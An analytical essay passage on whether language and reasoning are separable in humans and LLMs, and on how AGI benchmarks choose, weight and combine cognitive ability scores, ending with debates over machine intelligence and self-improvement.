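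They also reply to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argues that because so many words and sentences are ambiguous, language must be mainly for thinking and not for communicating. They answer that ambiguity helps communication, since it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener can tell from the context. Ambiguity is harder to explain if language is the medium of thought, because our thoughts don't seem ambiguous. This is a good answer to Chomsky, but a language well suited to communication could also be useful for thinking.

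### Where language may still help

In his 2024 rejoinder, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects the question of what language is for. He compares language to art, which has no purpose although people can communicate with it. He thinks that language creates thoughts instead of expressing thoughts we already have, and that we use it primarily to communicate with ourselves.

If Watumull is right, people who lose language should no longer be able to form the thoughts it creates. A follower of Chomsky might answer that aphasia destroys only the ability to get words in and out, and leaves an inner system of language intact. Fedorenko and her colleagues reply that the brain areas they study seem to be that inner system, because they are active in both producing and understanding language and respond to both word meanings and sentence structure. The patients they cite had lost both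 vocabulary and grammar, and their difficulties went beyond hearing and moving the mouth. Watumull would therefore need to name a kind of thought that these patients can't have, or show that their inner language survived.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes the more modest objection that language and thought could use separate mechanisms in adults without having developed separately. It adds that language may influence many kinds of thinking that nobody has tested in people with aphasia.

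There is some evidence that language helps reasoning develop. Teaching children or other primates a word for "same" can help them solve problems about relations between objects. When an experimenter calls the bigger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby", children can find it easier to attend to size. But Fedorenko and her colleagues note that language and reasoning areas are already separate in young children. They also discuss deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language, who may have little or no language for years. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

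The children also missed most of what others learn by asking and listening, so their delays don't show that they needed words to reason. But the distinction hardly matters for predicting a child's abilities, because a child without language loses both a possible tool for thinking and her main way of learning from others. She may still be able to communicate to some extent. Descartes, who treated speech as the sign of reason, also noticed that people born deaf invent signs to make themselves understood.

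### Separate mechanisms in LLMs

The double dissociation is easy to find in machines. Calculators and chess computers compute but cannot converse, while the chatbot ELIZA could keep up a conversation of sorts but could not do arithmetic. These cases show that engineers can build one ability without the other, but not whether the two are separate in a machine that has both.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) divides the language ability of LLMs into two parts. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of language, such as knowing to say "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". Functional competence is understanding and using language in the world, which includes reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Mahowald et al. found the formal competence of the LLMs of the time surprisingly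 good and their functional competence unreliable.

That is no longer a fair description. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that further training had markedly improved the reasoning of recent LLMs, though they still saw a gap, and the strongest LLMs now solve mathematical problems that most people could not begin to solve. This improvement also weakens the old observation as evidence that language and reasoning depend on separate mechanisms. No major LLM has shown the opposite dissociation, with excellent reasoning and broken grammar, so the old one might have meant only that reasoning is harder to learn than grammar.

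Hanna and colleagues looked for a better answer inside LLMs, where researchers can disable any connection and then restore it, which nobody can do in a patient's brain. They tested five LLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks that the models could do well. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word like "trult". The other five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box.

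For each task, the researchers searched for the *circuit*, the smallest set of connections that is enough for the LLM to do it. In one task, the LLM should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researchers ran the first phrase but replaced the signals outside the proposed circuit with those from the second phrase. If the LLM still favoured "are", the circuit was sufficient. They accepted circuits that kept at least 85% of the normal performance. Suppose the LLM normally gives plural verbs a probability 0.8 higher than singular ones after the first phrase, and 0.8 lower after the second. A circuit that keeps plural verbs ahead by 0.56 has recovered 1.36 of the 1.6 difference, or 85%.

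The circuits were small. The one for verb agreement used 0.71% of the connections on average, and the largest one mentioned, for remembering the colours of objects, used 3%. The study measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of functional tasks and for mixed pairs. If each circuit had 1,000 connections, two formal circuits would share about 260 and a mixed pair about 200. This difference is too small to suggest a single language network like the one Fedorenko and her colleagues find in the brain. The circuits for agreement and plurals used mostly different connections, both from each other and from the circuits for functional tasks.

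The researchers got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, while functional circuits did better on functional tasks. The formal tasks may have something in common that counting connections misses, perhaps because a few shared connections matter far more than the rest.

The study also criticises earlier claims to have found language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons (the small units that make up an LLM) that responded most differently to sentences and to lists of nonwords, much as researchers do with brain scans. The LLM performed worse when they set those neurons to zero. But a few neurons in an LLM have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so this method tends to select them whatever their function, and setting them to zero can damage everything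 the LLM does. To show that the units are for language, researchers would need to find that the LLM could still do other things without them.

Hanna and colleagues' own result applies to quite simple tasks. In the one closest to mathematics, the LLM has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a number above 42. An LLM can do this in a single step, whereas a proof or a plan takes many. The LLMs were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

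### Writing out the steps

LLMs often reason better when they write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Writing these steps could help for reasons unrelated to language, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that LLMs think in language. An LLM does about the same amount of computation for every token, so if it writes 200 tokens of working before a one-token answer, it does roughly 200 times as much computation as it would by answering immediately. It can also store results. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then read both numbers back and add them to get 1,692.

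Neither advantage depends on words. S.A., who could hardly use language, also did his sums on paper. A fairer test of whether LLMs reason in language would let them store the same amount of intermediate work in some other form and check whether they did as well. Words probably add little to arithmetic, but it is hard to see what else the steps could consist of when judging whether a contract is fair.

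The separation between language and reasoning inside an LLM is therefore compatible with its use of written steps. An LLM might use different connections for grammar and for comparing dates within a single step, but rely on text to carry its results from one step to the next. Much of what it learned about reasoning also came from text, through the explanations and worked examples in its training data that people wrote for one another.

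People depend on communication while they are learning. An adult with aphasia may be able to do long division but not follow a sentence, yet almost everyone who can do long division learned the method from someone else. Language and reasoning are therefore easier to separate in what people can do after training than in how they learned to do it.

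## Choosing the parts and adding them up

Even if language and reasoning are separate parts of intelligence, anyone who wants to measure intelligence must decide what the other parts are and how much each one counts. Researchers who compare AI systems with people have chosen different parts and weighted them differently.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It takes ten broad abilities from CHC theory, the hierarchy that psychologists built from human test scores, and adapts the human tests of those abilities for AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, lists ten "faculties" drawn from psychology and neuroscience. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses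 eight capabilities to help employers decide which work to give to AI.

### Three lists

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Prunty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, vision, hearing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storage in long-term memory, retrieval from it | Perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving, social cognition | Language, memory for facts, memory for events, social cognition, information integration and control, planning and simulation, instrumental reasoning, object permanence |
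| Language | Writing has its own domain, speech comes under hearing | Split between perception, generation and learning | Has its own place |
| Understanding other people | Under on-the-spot reasoning | Has its own place | Has its own place |
| Calculation | Has its own domain | Under reasoning | No separate place |
| Speed | A tenth of the total | Outside the ten faculties | No separate place |

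None of these lists includes computation in the broad sense, since it would cover nearly everything on them. Calculation is narrower, but only Hendrycks and colleagues give it a domain of its own.

Communication also spans several categories. Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing 10 of their 100 points. They give another 7 under hearing, for recognising speech and talking in a natural voice, and 2 under reasoning, for working out what other people believe. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* puts understanding language under perception, producing it under generation, and picking up a new language under learning. It also treats producing a message and deciding what to say as different abilities. By that division, Bauby's stroke took away most of his ability to generate language but left his ability to decide what to say.

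Prunty and colleagues started with 18 capabilities from research on human thinking. They had two LLMs rate nearly 20,000 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability they required. The two LLMs' ratings didn't agree for attention or for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required a lot of one capability usually required a lot of certain others.

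This merging depends on the questions. If every race in a country were a triathlon, it would be hard to tell from the results who was the better swimmer and who was the better runner, but swimming and running would still be two abilities. Prunty and colleagues accept that capabilities which often occur together may be quite distinct. Eight is therefore roughly the number of capabilities they could tell apart with their questions and their cut-off for merging. With more varied questions, they might have kept more of the original 18.

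The lists also differ over speed. Hendrycks and colleagues include ten kinds, among them reading speed, reaction time and the speed of moving a mouse pointer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* accepts that speed depends partly on thinking, since a better strategy can solve a problem sooner, but says it also depends on hardware and the network, so it "does not fit perfectly as a cognitive faculty". If faster chips raised GPT-5's speed score from 30 to 100, its total would rise by 7 points, although it would only be solving the same problems sooner.

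Speed matters. A self-driving car that recognises a pedestrian ten seconds too late has failed at the task. The DeepMind researchers would measure speed within each faculty instead of adding it as an eleventh. This seems the better choice, because a system can be fast at reading and slow at interpreting pictures, as GPT-5 was.

### What could make a list right

Human test scores are one possible basis for choosing the parts. Hendrycks and colleagues call Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. But most of the evidence for it comes from differences between people, so it is a poor guide to abilities that all people share. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can usually take such abilities for granted in an adult but not in a machine. One example is object permanence, which includes knowing that a cup still exists after someone has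 put it in a cupboard. It was, on average, the weakest of the eight capabilities in the six AI systems they tested.

A list based on human abilities can also leave out abilities that only machines have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of lidar, which measures distances with laser light. LLMs also take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. The DeepMind researchers included direct text input, with the condition that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

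All three groups of researchers defend their lists as useful, not as uniquely correct. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes its list as a practical starting point, not an attempt at the definitive account of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues say their weights are one of many possible sets and their list isn't exhaustive. For instance, it leaves out control of bodily movement, which Gardner counts as an intelligence. Prunty and colleagues offer their scores as a way to find promising tasks for a trial, and don't claim that the scores predict how often a system will succeed.

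This is a reasonable defence, since people can use a map of postal districts without thinking that the boundaries exist in nature. But if usefulness is the standard, the lists can't be evidence that intelligence really has eight parts or ten, and someone with a different purpose can draw up a different list. The lists then also need to pass a practical test, such as predicting which jobs a system will do badly.

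None of the three has yet passed such a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Prunty and colleagues did check their statistical method. They invented 20 artificial agents with known capabilities, simulated the agents' answers and tried to recover the capabilities from them. The correlation between true and recovered values was at least 0.76 for every capability. But they used the same assumptions to generate the answers as to analyse them, so the check shows that the method works if those assumptions are true. They acknowledge that it can't show whether the assumptions are true.

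### One total for GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The table rescales their results so that the maximum score in each domain is 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
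| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's ten scores average 57%. The average would be 52% without mathematics and 63% without memory storage, so it depends on which abilities are included. It also depends on their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight to emphasise breadth. Legg and Hutter weighted their environments on the principle that simpler ones should count more, but it is hard to think of a principle that would settle how much hearing should count compared with mathematics.

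The total also differs in kind from *g*, although the ten domains come from a theory with *g* at the top. It is an average, which Hendrycks and colleagues could calculate even if the ten abilities were unrelated.

In an arithmetic mean, a high score in one domain can make up for a low one in another, a property called *compensability*. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage because it didn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next, but its perfect scores in mathematics and writing kept its total above 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

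### Fourati's means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong way to combine the scores. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, so a high score in one shouldn't cancel out a failure in another. He proposes a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

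where s₁ to s_n are the scores in the n domains. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* gets smaller, the lowest scores have more influence. At *p* = 0 the formula would involve dividing by zero, so Fourati uses the value it approaches, which is the geometric mean (the nth root of all the scores multiplied together). The effect is easiest to see with only two domains.

| *p* | Name | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
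|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

Fourati doesn't choose a single value of *p*. He averages the results over every value from −1 to 1, which is the same as measuring the area under a curve of the means and dividing by its width. For GPT-5 he reports 58 for the arithmetic mean, 16 for the geometric mean and 24 for the area score. For GPT-4 the figures are 27, 0 and 7. (The 58 looks like a slip, since the domain scores in his own appendix average 57.)

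GPT-5's zero causes a difficulty. Any product that includes a zero is zero, so its geometric mean should be 0, however well it did elsewhere. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a very small number, the *floor*, which he describes as the smallest ability that a test could detect. The choice of floor then has a large effect on the result:

| Floor, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Geometric mean | Area score |
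|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 36 |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 23 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 23 |

With ten domains, each time the floor is divided by ten, the geometric mean falls by about 21%, because the tenth root of 1/10 is 0.79. Nothing about GPT-5 determines how low the floor should be. Fourati sets it at 0.000001. His main formula applies that floor to scores out of 100, but his appendix applies it to scores out of 1, which makes it equivalent to 0.0001 out of 100. His figure of 16 fits the appendix's version.

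The area score is more stable once the floor is tiny, because all the means with *p* well below zero are then close to 0 and can't fall much further. But as a result, nearly half of the range of *p* adds almost nothing to the score of any system that scores zero on one ability, whatever its other abilities.

The geometric mean is also an odd guide to what to improve. With a floor of 0.0001, raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 1, the equivalent of getting one memory question in a hundred right, would add 23 points to its geometric mean, while raising its speed from 30 to a perfect 100 would add 2. Fourati simulates a rise in memory storage from 0 to 30 and takes the large gain as a sign that fixing the weakest ability matters most. That may well be true, but the size of the gain comes mainly from the floor.

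### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Fourati gives two reasons for limiting how much a strength in one ability can compensate for a weakness in another. He takes the positive correlations between people's abilities as evidence that the abilities reinforce each other. Also, the performance of a complex system often depends on its weakest component.

The correlations are weak support because they concern differences between people, and are compatible with one ability making up for another within a person. For example, people with good memories may tend to reason well, and someone with a bad memory may still get by through good reasoning.

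The point about weak components is better, but how far it applies depends on the task. In Prunty and colleagues' examples, someone who forgets to do things can compensate by planning carefully, but someone who can't retain learned skills can't drive, however good their spatial reasoning is. If both examples are right, no single value of the exponent *p* is correct for intelligence in general. Prunty and colleagues therefore leave it adjustable and use the geometric mean as their default.

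People with disabilities provide a harder case for Fourati. Suppose a deaf mathematician who uses sign language scores 0 for hearing and 100 in the other nine domains. Her arithmetic mean is 90. With a floor of 0.0001, her geometric mean is 25 and her area score is 38. No one who knew her would think she had only a quarter of a normal adult's intelligence. Fourati could reply that hearing isn't an essential ability and should come off the list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* partly agrees, saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. But the choice of list matters even more under a strict rule, because one inessential item can sharply lower the score.

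Fourati also claims support from other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Both scores are closer to GPT-5's area score of 24 than to its arithmetic mean. GPT-4's area score of 7 is close to the 6% it scored on a collection of hard reasoning problems. This is thin evidence, because one can find a benchmark to match almost any total. GPT-5.1's scores in his appendix of 17 benchmarks range from 1% to 94%.

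The choice of rule changes whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes out ahead on those 17 benchmarks, even though neither model scored zero on any of them. GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean, 58 to 57, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher geometric mean, 42 to 40. The main reason is a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads by both rules.

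The geometric mean does have one advantage when the components have no common unit. It isn't clear, for example, that 10 points of hearing are worth 10 points of mathematics. If we doubled every system's hearing score, hearing would count for more in the arithmetic mean, which might then rank two systems differently. Every geometric mean would rise by the same proportion, so the ranking would stay the same. A floor of 1 removes this advantage, because a hearing score of 0 would still be raised to 1 while the other hearing scores doubled.

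Hendrycks and Fourati would recognise the same systems as AGI, because a system can reach 100 on either measure only by scoring 100 in all ten domains. They differ only over how to describe a system that falls short. The description still matters, because "57% of the way there" and "24% of the way there" would give very different impressions of the same profile.

### Profiles without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a separate score for each faculty rather than a total. An AI system and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would do the same tasks, and the score for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system beats. This gives all the faculties a common unit, and nobody has to decide how much hearing should count relative to mathematics.

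But percentiles can mislead in another way. If nearly all adults score between 96 and 100 on recognising everyday objects, a system that scores 95 will rank near the bottom, although it makes only slightly more mistakes than they do. And once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise any further, even if the system improves. On an arithmetic test, for example, a calculator would rank at the top, and so would one a million times faster.

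The same problem of adding up arises within each part. Reasoning, for instance, includes deduction, induction, analogy and mathematics, and someone has to combine these into one score before calculating a percentile for reasoning. The researchers mention a simple aggregate or a statistical model of the kind Epoch AI uses for its index, but leave the choice open.

They describe a system that is above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. If scores in the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, only about one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would beat about one person in 11 at everything and lose to another one in 11 at everything. The other nine would each be better than the system at some things and worse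 at others, so the profile doesn't show which is more intelligent.

A much stronger system would leave few such cases. If it were at the 99th percentile in each of the ten faculties, at most 1% of people could beat it in a given faculty, so at most 10% could beat it in one or more. The system would therefore be better than at least 90% of people in all ten.

The researchers don't compute a total, but they imply a rule for combining the scores when they discuss generality. They say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is the strictest rule in Fourati's family of rules, which counts only the lowest score.

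Employers can take the weights from the job, without having to judge generality. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 workers to choose the five most important activities in their work and, for each, to divide 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. They combined these weights with the profiles of six AI systems to score each system on 18 activities, such as coding, checking and building rapport. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18. When the researchers varied how far strengths could make up for weaknesses, it lost first place only in administration, and only at the most lenient setting.

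For those six systems, a single ranking would have served an employer almost as well as the profiles, partly because workers weighted planning, language and memory heavily in nearly every activity. But the six came from only two companies, and their profiles had similar shapes. The choice of weights would have mattered more if one of the systems had been a chess program.

### Where the system ends

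A score also depends on what counts as part of the system. GPT-5 often states falsehoods from memory, but it can avoid some of these mistakes by searching the internet. It can't store new memories, but software can save notes about a user and show them to it later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as substitutes for the missing abilities. They argue that a long record of past conversations takes a lot of computation to process, can overload the system's attention, and stops working when a task takes weeks.

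If an evaluator did count them and they worked perfectly, GPT-5 would get full marks for memory storage and regain the 4 points it lost for false memories, raising its total from 57 to 71. Its geometric mean, with a floor of 0.0001, would rise from 15 to about 65. Under Fourati's rule, most of GPT-5's distance from AGI could depend on whether the evaluator counts a notebook as part of the system.

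*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. The paper's reasons are that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be impossible to separate, and that human brains have specialised parts too. The paper acknowledges that this has an odd consequence, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test, since a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can look up the answers. The paper's partial solution is to let the human participants use the same tools. Prunty and colleagues instead tested the models alone, and noted that software that tracks hidden objects would in effect supply object permanence.

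The same issue arises with people. S.A. did his arithmetic on paper, and would probably have solved fewer problems without it. Most of us would still say the ability was his, because the paper only stored numbers he had worked out, whereas a calculator would have worked them out for him. This suggests counting a tool as part of the test conditions if it only stores or carries information, and as part of the system if it also computes. But the line is hard to draw for a machine whose memory and processing are both software.

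A recent result shows how much the storing and carrying of information can matter. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player must explore each game, work out its rules and aim, and plan what to do. An AI model plays through a *harness*, software that passes information between the model and the game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

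With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. It also cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

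Both of Astra's runs used the same model, so the difference comes from how much of its earlier work reached its later steps. More reasoning at each step didn't make up for losing that work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The second harness improved communication between agents if we think of each step as a separate agent, or one agent's memory if we think of the whole run as a single agent.

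The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals, because it comes from the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. TNW criticises a widely shared comparison, which it had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. There is a stronger case for using 99.9% to compare Astra with people, because people who play the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

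## What the dispute changes in arguments about machine intelligence

People usually argue about intelligence to prove something else, such as that a chatbot is less impressive than it looks, that predictions of superhuman AI make no sense, or that AI will soon start to improve itself. These arguments depend on the bundle view and the unity view in different ways, and sometimes on neither.

### "It isn't really intelligent"

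In *Un-bundling intelligence*, Robin Stewart discusses the common remark that a chatbot may be able to tutor you in chemistry or search for new drugs, but it isn't really intelligent. People said much the same in the 1960s and 1970s about computers that solved thousands of equations in a second, although a person who calculated that fast would have seemed extraordinarily intelligent. Once machines could do it, people took fast calculation out of the bundle of abilities they called intelligence, so that the word could still mean what only humans can do. Stewart points out that this makes the remark about chatbots a tautology. If only humans can be intelligent by definition, we learn nothing from the remark about what chatbots can do or how they will affect us.

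John Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, also complains about people who define intelligence as whatever AI can't do yet. He borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human abilities to a landscape and machines to water rising over it. The water covered arithmetic and record-keeping first. A 2017 drawing of this landscape shows art, programming and theorem proving as peaks, and by 2025 Vastola thought all three were arguably at least partly under water. Under the definition he criticizes, no machine would count as intelligent until machines could do everything people can.

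People can have a good reason to drop a criterion for intelligence after a machine meets it. Fast calculation is a fairly good sign of other abilities in people, because those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It is a poor sign in machines, since the first computers calculated superbly and could do almost nothing else. Kasparov's chess was some evidence that he would do well on other tests, but Deep Blue's wasn't, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general ability in machines.

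To tell a correction from an excuse, we can ask what the critic now predicts. If a critic says that a chess program isn't intelligent because it can't do anything else, we can test that claim by giving the program other tasks. If it succeeds at one after another, the critic has to give up the claim. Someone who is only protecting a conclusion will make no such prediction, or will find a new objection each time. It also helps if critics state their criterion in advance. In 2019, Chollet proposed efficiency in learning new skills as his criterion, so others can hold him to it as AI improves.

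On the bundle view, there was never a reason to exclude calculation from intelligence. A calculator has one component of intelligence and lacks the others, and a critic of chatbots should say which components chatbots lack. On the unity view, calculation may only have been evidence of a single underlying capacity, such as a general ability to learn. A critic can then discard calculation if it turns out to be weak evidence, but still has to say what it was evidence of.

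Vastola also reports an argument from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that we can recognise progress without a definition. The Wright brothers never had to define flying. Their early machines could cover only tens of feet and had much less control than a bird, but within a few years they could fly for tens of miles, and anyone could see the improvement. This is a good reply to someone who won't acknowledge any progress in AI until intelligence is defined, but it is less helpful for deciding how much progress there has been. People who disagreed about whether a glider "really" flew could still agree on how far it went, whereas AI has no measure that everyone accepts.

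### Leaving the word out

*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, an e-book chapter, offers a way to find out whether two people disagree about more than a word. In one of its examples, Albert and Barry disagree about the old puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says yes, meaning that the air vibrates, while Barry says no, meaning that nobody has an experience of hearing. If they stop using the word "sound", they will find that they agree on both points. We can do the same with "intelligence" by saying what we mean without using the word, as in the party game Taboo.

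The chapter includes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's story about a panel with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent, because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky asked whether that would apply even to a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew to another star. We can drop the word "intelligent" and ask Lanier whether a machine could ever do those things. If he says yes, he and Yudkowsky may agree about what machines can do and differ only over what to call it. If he says no, they disagree about what machines can do, and Lanier needs an argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of "intelligent".

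"It isn't really intelligent" can likewise mean several things, and some are much easier to check than others.

| What the speaker might mean | How to check |
|---|---|
| It can't learn an unfamiliar game in a few attempts | Let it play some |
| Its skill at this task doesn't carry over to others | Test it on the others |
| It can't finish a long project without help | Give it one and don't help |
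| It has no conscious experiences | There is no agreed test |

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence about learning unfamiliar games but not about consciousness. A critic who first claimed that machines can't learn unfamiliar games, then responded to those scores by claiming that machines aren't conscious, would have changed the subject.

Replacing the word "intelligence" doesn't always end the argument, because the replacement can be just as unclear. The chapter uses "efficient cross-domain optimization" instead, meaning success at reaching goals in many areas, relative to the resources used. But a bee is good at building hives and a beaver at building dams, so we still have to decide which areas to include and how much each one counts. Supporters of the unity and bundle views could both adopt this phrase and then have the same disagreement about "cross-domain".

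### "Smarter than humans means nothing"

Kelly argued that calling a machine smarter than humans is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Even with many dimensions, one profile of abilities clearly exceeds another if it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. How often this happens depends on how strongly the components are correlated.

Suppose intelligence has ten unrelated components and we pick two people at random. The chance that the first person scores higher on all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The second person has the same chance, so one of them scores higher on all ten in only 1 pair in 512. If the components were perfectly correlated, this would happen in every pair unless the two people were equal. The table shows the cases in between, assuming that scores follow bell curves and every pair of components has the same correlation.

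| Correlation between components | 2 components | 5 components | 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 49% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 71% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kelly is therefore right about most pairs of people if the profile is long. Even at a correlation of 0.7, we can rank only about a third of pairs on ten components without choosing weights. But this suggests only that many pairs have no clear order, which is a much weaker claim than that "smarter" has no meaning.

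The table also assumes that both profiles come from the same population, but a machine's may come from a different one. A machine that scored two standard deviations above the human average on each of ten unrelated components would outscore about 79% of people on all ten. At three standard deviations, it would outscore about 99%. Low correlations make it hard to rank people, but they don't prevent a machine from being far ahead of nearly everyone. Kelly needs a reason beyond the number of dimensions to think that machines will always have serious weaknesses.

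Vastola quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's analogy of an "athletic quotient" that was supposed to predict who would win gold in every Olympic sport. Vastola adds that some athletic abilities may be incompatible, because someone strong enough to lift 500 kilograms is probably too bulky to win at gymnastics. If mental abilities conflicted in the same way, no system could be best at all of them. But this argument has the same problem as Lawrence's general vehicle, since a computer system can switch between specialised programs, while the weightlifter has only one body.

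Current AI models rank differently on different tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a fixed-budget run of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. But in OpenAI's own table of results, Fable 5.1 led by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, when the models could use tools. The FrontierMath Erdős result is weaker evidence of a lead because the difference is only two problems. If both leads are real, neither model is simply smarter than the other, and a user has to decide which kind of task matters more.

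Some reversals are due to chance. R&D World reports Anthropic's results on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%. Anthropic puts the standard error, a measure of how much a score might vary by chance, at 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. Fable 5.1's lead is therefore too large to be luck, but Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 could easily be. Chance reversals become more likely as more benchmarks are compared. If one model were truly better than another on ten benchmarks, each time by one standard error of the difference, it would still score lower on at least one of them about 82% of the time.

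Warnings about superhuman AI don't necessarily need a single scale of intelligence either. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the claim that intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, replies that this is stronger than what Bostrom says. Bostrom doesn't need the stronger claim. As Vastola notes, humans are more dangerous than tigers because we can make things that contain or disable them. A tiger may be better than us at stalking prey, but that doesn't help it escape from a cage. A machine that was better than people at planning, persuading and designing weapons could be dangerous even if it were worse at recognising birdsong.

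### "Intelligence can improve itself"

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". His argument seems to require that intelligence be one capacity, so that a machine with more of it would be better at everything, including designing machines with still more of it.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson objects that "intelligence" covers basically all mental tasks, so a machine can't improve it without making many separate improvements. One of his examples is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to computer professionals. The team didn't pull far ahead of everyone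 else despite its head start on some of the most useful tools of the century, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

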